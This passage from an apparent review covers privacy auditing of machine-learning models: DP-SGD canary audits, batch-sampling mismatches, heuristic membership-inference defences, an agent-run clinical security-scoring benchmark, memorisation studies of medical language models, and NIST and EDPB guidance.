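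Some of the gap comes from the method itself. In a simplified test where the auditor saw each canary's membership with Gaussian noise added, the true ε was 4.38, but the audit gave a lower bound of only 2.675. The definition of differential privacy allows a procedure that usually reveals little but rarely exposes many canaries at once, and the audit must account for this. DP-SGD is unlikely to fail this way, but Steinke and colleagues see no obvious general way to rule it out. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) confirms that careful tuning does not close the gap for Gaussian noise.

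Better canaries can strengthen an audit of a language model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compared several kinds on a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. "High-temperature" canaries, made by choosing words more randomly than usual, worked best for membership inference. Canaries with more moderate randomness worked better for testing whether an attacker could reconstruct the text. VaultGemma's technical report describes a memorisation test but no canary audit, so outsiders have to rely on the privacy proof and on Google having implemented the method correctly.

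### Batches that don't match the proof

A guarantee can also be wrong because the training code draws batches differently than the proof assumes. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example has an independent chance of entering each batch. Many developers instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, as in ordinary training.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records and trains with batches of about 100, so one pass takes 100 steps. With Poisson sampling, a patient's record has a 37% chance of never being used in that pass and a 26% chance of being used more than once. Shuffling uses the record exactly once, so an attacker has less uncertainty about how it was used. Shuffling also makes the batches depend on one another, because a record in one batch can't be in any other batch of the same pass.

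Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that shuffling and Poisson sampling can have substantially different privacy guarantees, although developers commonly shuffled their data and reported the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the result from one pass over the data to several. Shuffling is attractive because Poisson batches vary in size, which slows training, and because it lets developers add privacy to their existing software. Many large implementations still use shuffling, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

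VaultGemma avoids the mismatch by using a version of Poisson sampling from *Scalable DP-SGD*. The software draws each batch at random, then pads it with blanks if it is too small or cuts it down if it is too large, and the ε calculation accounts for this. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch, so the correct method added little overhead at this scale.

### Private training against heuristic defences

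Designers of heuristic defences often argue that DP-SGD costs too much accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tested this argument on five defences against membership inference, all on CIFAR-10:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The final model learns to imitate, for each image, only models that did not train on it.
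- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains a first model on the real images, uses it to generate and label synthetic ones, and trains the final model on those.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They approximated the most vulnerable records with 500 canaries. For each defence, they trained 64 models, with every canary in half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 as reference models. Mislabelled images made good canaries for most defences, because a model can reproduce the wrong label only by memorising it. Self-supervised training ignores labels, so for that they used images from another dataset that looked unlike the rest of the data. For SELENA, they used mislabelled images that had a duplicate in the data, because models that hadn't trained on the duplicate could still have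 trained on the mislabelled image and passed its wrong label on to the final model.

They also adapted the attacks where they could. HAMP hides the confidence scores, so the attack on it checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image. For self-supervised learning, the attack measured how similar the network's internal representations of two altered versions of an image were, since training on an image makes them more alike.

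The last two columns show the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Defence | Accuracy | Standard attack, average images | Adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
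| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD leaked the least of the five defences under the standard attack but nearly the most on the canaries. The first model's memorised labels evidently carried over to the final model, even though DFKD's designers had reasoned that training only on synthetic images would make it private.

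At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five heuristic defences. The papers that introduced those defences had made DP-SGD look worse by comparing them with versions of it that were at most 80% accurate. Those versions used enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, while the heuristic defences had no guarantee. Aerni and colleagues made the comparison fairer by reducing the noise and using newer training techniques until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences.

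With ε in the thousands, the formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection, so DP-SGD was a heuristic defence in this test. Like the other figures in the table, its low leakage is an empirical result, and a better attack could raise it. Aerni and colleagues used a standard attack, LiRA, against DP-SGD because they knew of no stronger one for an attacker who sees only the final model. They also tested only one dataset of small images.

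SELENA and DFKD were still more accurate than any version of DP-SGD. When the researchers pushed DP-SGD to nearly 92% accuracy, it leaked more on the canaries than SELENA did. They suspect that no defence can protect the most vulnerable images at that accuracy without extra public data, and they cite Feldman's argument about rare examples.

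## Auditing a clinical model before release: what an assessment tests and misses

Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models for each defence they compared. Few hospitals could do that, and few employ anyone who can adapt an attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tests a cheaper option, in which an AI agent follows written instructions to attack a clinical model and reports a single score.

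### Four tests and one score

The agent works in a sealed container with a trained model, a table of patient data and a command line. The instructions outline four tests but include no working code. The agent has at most 40 commands to write the code, run the tests, combine the results and save a short report.

1. **Gradient perturbation.** The agent shifts the measurements of 100 patients by a fixed amount, using the fast gradient sign method. Some of the models are made of decision trees, which have no gradient, so the agent takes the gradient from a simple substitute model. The score is 1 minus the fall in the model's diagnostic AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.
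2. **Membership inference.** The agent trains four shadow models and uses them to build an attack. An attack that is right half the time gives a score of 1, and one that is always right gives 0.
3. **Calibration.** The agent sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with what happened. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of about 70% and 60 of them die, the gap is 10 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the score is 1 − 12 × ECE, or 0 if that is negative.
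4. **Distance to the decision boundary.** Starting from each of 50 correctly classified patients, the agent moves in small steps towards the nearest patient with the opposite label until the model changes its answer. The score is the average number of steps divided by the maximum, 100.

The Security Posture Score is a weighted average of the four:

$$\text{SPS}=100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{gradient}}+0.25\,s_{\text{membership}}+0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}}+0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}})$$

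A model with 80 points or more gets the verdict "production", one with 65 to 80 gets "conditional", and anything lower is "not recommended".

Eniolade prepared six models for the agents to audit. Three classify breast tumours, using a public dataset of 569 samples, and three predict deaths in intensive care from about 70,000 records. Each set has a logistic regression with no defence, a random forest with corrected probabilities, and a set of boosted decision trees with adversarial training. Eniolade's own solution gave these scores:

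| Model | Gradient | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, no defence | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast, corrected probabilities | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.2 |
| Breast, adversarial training | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, no defence | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, corrected probabilities | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 |
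| Intensive care, adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

### The 54 runs

Three language models each audited the six clinical models three times.

| Agent | Runs with full marks | Commands per run | Charges for 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 3–9 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 3–28 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 (61%) | 4–40 | $27 |

GPT-4o ended five sessions without saving a report and once saved an empty file. In its other failure, it measured all four components correctly but combined them into a total of 34.8 instead of 56.8. Because it had only 18 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 39% to 80%. All three language models now have successors, so these figures are a poor guide to what today's agents can do.

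The perfect results show that an agent can turn clear instructions into working attacks for less than a dollar a run. Claude needed about 25 minutes for all six models. But the agents did not have to decide which attacks suited a model or judge whether the instructions made sense.

The agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Claude's three totals for each model were identical to two decimal places, but it chose 42 as its random seed every time, the same seed as in Eniolade's solution. An agent got full marks if its total was within 5 points of the reference and each component was within 0.10. The last model in the table scores 77.7, so an agent could have reported 82 with the verdict "production" instead of "conditional" and still received full marks, though none did.

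### What a good total can hide

The breast tumour model with corrected probabilities had an AUC above 0.99 on unaltered data. The gradient attack lowered it by 0.479, leaving the model little better than guessing, but the assessment still rated it "conditional". A model whose AUC fell from 1 to 0.5 could get the top verdict, since perfect results on the other tests would bring its total to 100 × (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65) = 82.5. Eniolade writes that such a model scores near 0 on the gradient test, but the formula gives it 0.5. A model scores 0 only if the attack makes it rank every healthy patient above every sick one, as almost happened to the undefended breast model.

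A model that let an attacker identify every training patient could still score 75. Requiring a minimum score on each test would fail such a model, however the tests are weighted. The weights come from an earlier preprint by Eniolade, who consulted clinical, regulatory and security specialists but notes that nobody has independently validated the framework.

The membership test may not measure leakage. Under the instructions, the agent uses 20% of the training data as "non-members", which for the breast data is 91 of the 455 training records. If the clinical model trained on all 455, as the paper's description suggests, those 91 patients are members too. The attack then compares members with members and can't do better than guessing, however much the model has memorised. This would explain why all six models scored at least 0.965, including the random forests, which usually fit their training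 records closely. Claude and GPT-4.1 reproduced the reference scores in all 36 runs. The logs don't record the agents' individual steps, so there is no way to check whether either identified a problem.

Even with true non-members, this would be a basic attack. Its single accuracy figure, averaged over at most 400 patients, could hide highly exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found.

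Units affect the other attacks. The breast data is unscaled, so a tumour's area may be several hundred while its smoothness is about 0.1. The gradient test shifts both by 0.15, which hardly changes the area but more than doubles a typical smoothness. The boundary test takes at most 100 steps of 0.05, a total distance of 5, which is too short to reach most patients whose tumours differ in area by tens or hundreds. The breast models' near-perfect boundary scores probably come from the units. On the intensive care data, which is scaled, the same test gave scores of 0.23 to 0.44.

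The perfect gradient scores of the adversarially trained models are also hard to interpret. Those models were trained on the same kind of attack that the test uses, and early image classifiers trained this way still failed against attacks with more steps. Eniolade acknowledges that the scores may also be perfect because the substitute model's gradient points in the wrong direction for decision trees. None of the six models is a neural network. An audit of a neural network could use its real gradients and a stronger attack, but it would need new settings for the other tests.

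### What an attacker could learn about a patient

None of the four tests measures how much a leak would harm a patient. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) call for tests that measure both leakage under realistic attacks and performance on safety-critical tasks. They note that no standard benchmarks of this kind exist for health data. Two studies by overlapping teams begin to fill this gap by varying how much the attacker already knows about a patient.

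The earlier paper, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), was led from MIT and tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. Such a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's record was in the training data.

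In their main test, the researchers gave the model either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. They removed codes directly related to the sensitive condition, then sampled many continuations. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of those continuations. The table gives the AUC for predicting each type of condition, with the number of patients flagged in brackets.

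| The attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 (0) | 0.62 (0) | 0.60 (0) |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 (6) | 0.71 (49) | 0.67 (8) |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 (8) | 0.72 (41) | 0.68 (11) |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 (23) | 0.75 (162) | 0.72 (202) |

When the model was given 50 codes, between 41% and 72% of the flagged patients had the condition, depending on its type. But a model that had learned only general medicine would also improve with more information. In one flagged record, a very low count of one type of immune cell led the model to predict HIV, which is a reasonable medical inference. Another record described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations.

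Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether a prediction came from memorisation or inference by changing the patient's age and checking whether the prediction disappeared. For one patient with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that they came from a general pattern. The method also worked on a toy model with a planted memory, where changing one digit of the input cut the rate of the memorised output from 100% to about 2.5%. However, a real model might identify a patient from the rest of the record, and changing only the age would not detect that.

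The assessment also included a membership test, which found no significant difference between 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data. This is weak evidence of privacy because the test works much like Min-K%, which did barely better than guessing on OLMo 2.

### What an appointment reminder can unlock

The second study separates memory from inference better. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family doctors. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they chose 400 patients. Half had notes in the training data and half did not, and about 100 patients in each half had the diagnosis. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

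They then gave the model some facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. If the model did equally well on patients it had never trained on, it must have been inferring the diagnosis from the facts in the prompt. These are the average results for the six diagnoses:

| The attacker knows | AUC for patients in the training data | Advantage over patients outside it |
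|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

The last row holds information like that in an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might see. With that information, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For patients outside the training data, the AUCs were only about 0.62 and 0.50, so most of the leak came from training.

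These AUCs count only generated notes that mention the diagnosis. For both abortion and HIV, that was about a third of notes, averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge. When the model was given the appointment details, its precision for HIV was 100%, but nearly half the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9% in the training data. The test included roughly 110 HIV-negative patients, so the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. At a prevalence of 0.9%, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce more false reports than there are patients with HIV.

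Ronaghi and colleagues also measured copying, counting any run of 30 or more tokens that matched the patient's notes. On average, copied text made up 4.8% of a generated note when the attacker knew only public facts, and 85.6% when the attacker had the opening sections of the patient's latest note. When the attacker had only the appointment details, 95.9% of generated notes contained some copied text, which came from an average of nearly three of the patient's notes.

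However, 36% of the tokens copied with the appointment details came from templates, such as standard lists of normal findings, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in several patients' notes. Counting every match as a leak would therefore greatly overstate the harm. Doctors often paste old text into new notes, which probably makes the real leaks worse because models memorise repeated text more. Of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

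The researchers made leakage more likely by keeping names in the notes, including only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, training on the data three times, and testing the model before any post-training. Removing names would probably weaken this attack, but automatic removal misses some details, and an unusual job or family history can still identify someone. The results show that a serious leak can happen, but not how common such leaks are in deployed clinical models.

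### What official guidance asks for

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists several threats that Eniolade's four tests leave out. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and property inference, in which an attacker learns a general fact about that data, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Differential privacy doesn't prevent property inference, because it limits the influence of individual records, not of whole groups.

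The guidance is voluntary, and it deliberately does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. It recommends measuring accuracy, robustness and privacy together and comparing defences on a Pareto plot, which has a separate axis for each property. One defence is clearly better than another only if it improves at least one property without worsening any. With separate axes, a hospital could see a sharp drop on one test that a weighted average would hide.

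Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing privately trained models with attacks, such as canary audits, as well as proving a privacy guarantee. They also warn that testing before release may not be enough, because most defences have not been proven to work. The March 2025 edition of their taxonomy is still current in late 2026, although NIST has noted an error to correct in a future revision.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a separate NIST publication, helps buyers judge claims about differential privacy. It was finalised in March 2025 after a 2023 draft. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can be re-identified if customers use its software. Differential privacy does not support that guarantee, so a hospital should ask for ε, δ and the privacy unit, and for evidence that the code matches the proof. The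 guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software.

In Europe, an audit can help decide whether data protection law applies to a model. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the training subjects directly from the model and that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An appointment reminder is surely one of these means, so the model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested would be very hard to call anonymous.

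The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so regulators decide case by case from the developer's documentation. This documentation can include the results of attacks, as well as evidence of how the developer limited the personal data it collected and made people harder to identify. A Security Posture Score would help little here, because three-quarters of it is unrelated to personal data.

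Developers have a strong incentive to claim that a model is anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the law would not apply to the model's later operation. When a model does contain personal data, regulators will consider whether a hospital that obtained it from someone else suitably checked that the developer had not processed the data unlawfully. The EDPB's work programme for 2024–2025 planned separate guidelines on anonymisation.

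### Open testing tools

Several of these tests are available as free software. Vassilev and colleagues name two libraries for membership inference, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter. The code for the clinical studies is also published.

| Tool | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Accuracy of an image classifier under four standard attacks |
| TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter | Success of membership inference attacks |
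| Toolkit by Tonekaboni and colleagues | Whether a model of coded health records reveals sensitive conditions, and to an attacker with how much knowledge |
| Framework by Ronaghi and colleagues | Copied text and disclosed diagnoses in notes written by a medical language model |
| Audit task by Eniolade | The four component scores and their weighted total |

A hospital can run the tools in the first two rows on a finished model if it has suitable test data. Ronaghi and colleagues say that applying their framework to another model requires only a list of patterns that mark template text in its training notes. In practice, a hospital also needs reliable diagnoses for the patients in the test and a matched group of patients whose notes it must set aside before training starts, so that the model never sees them.
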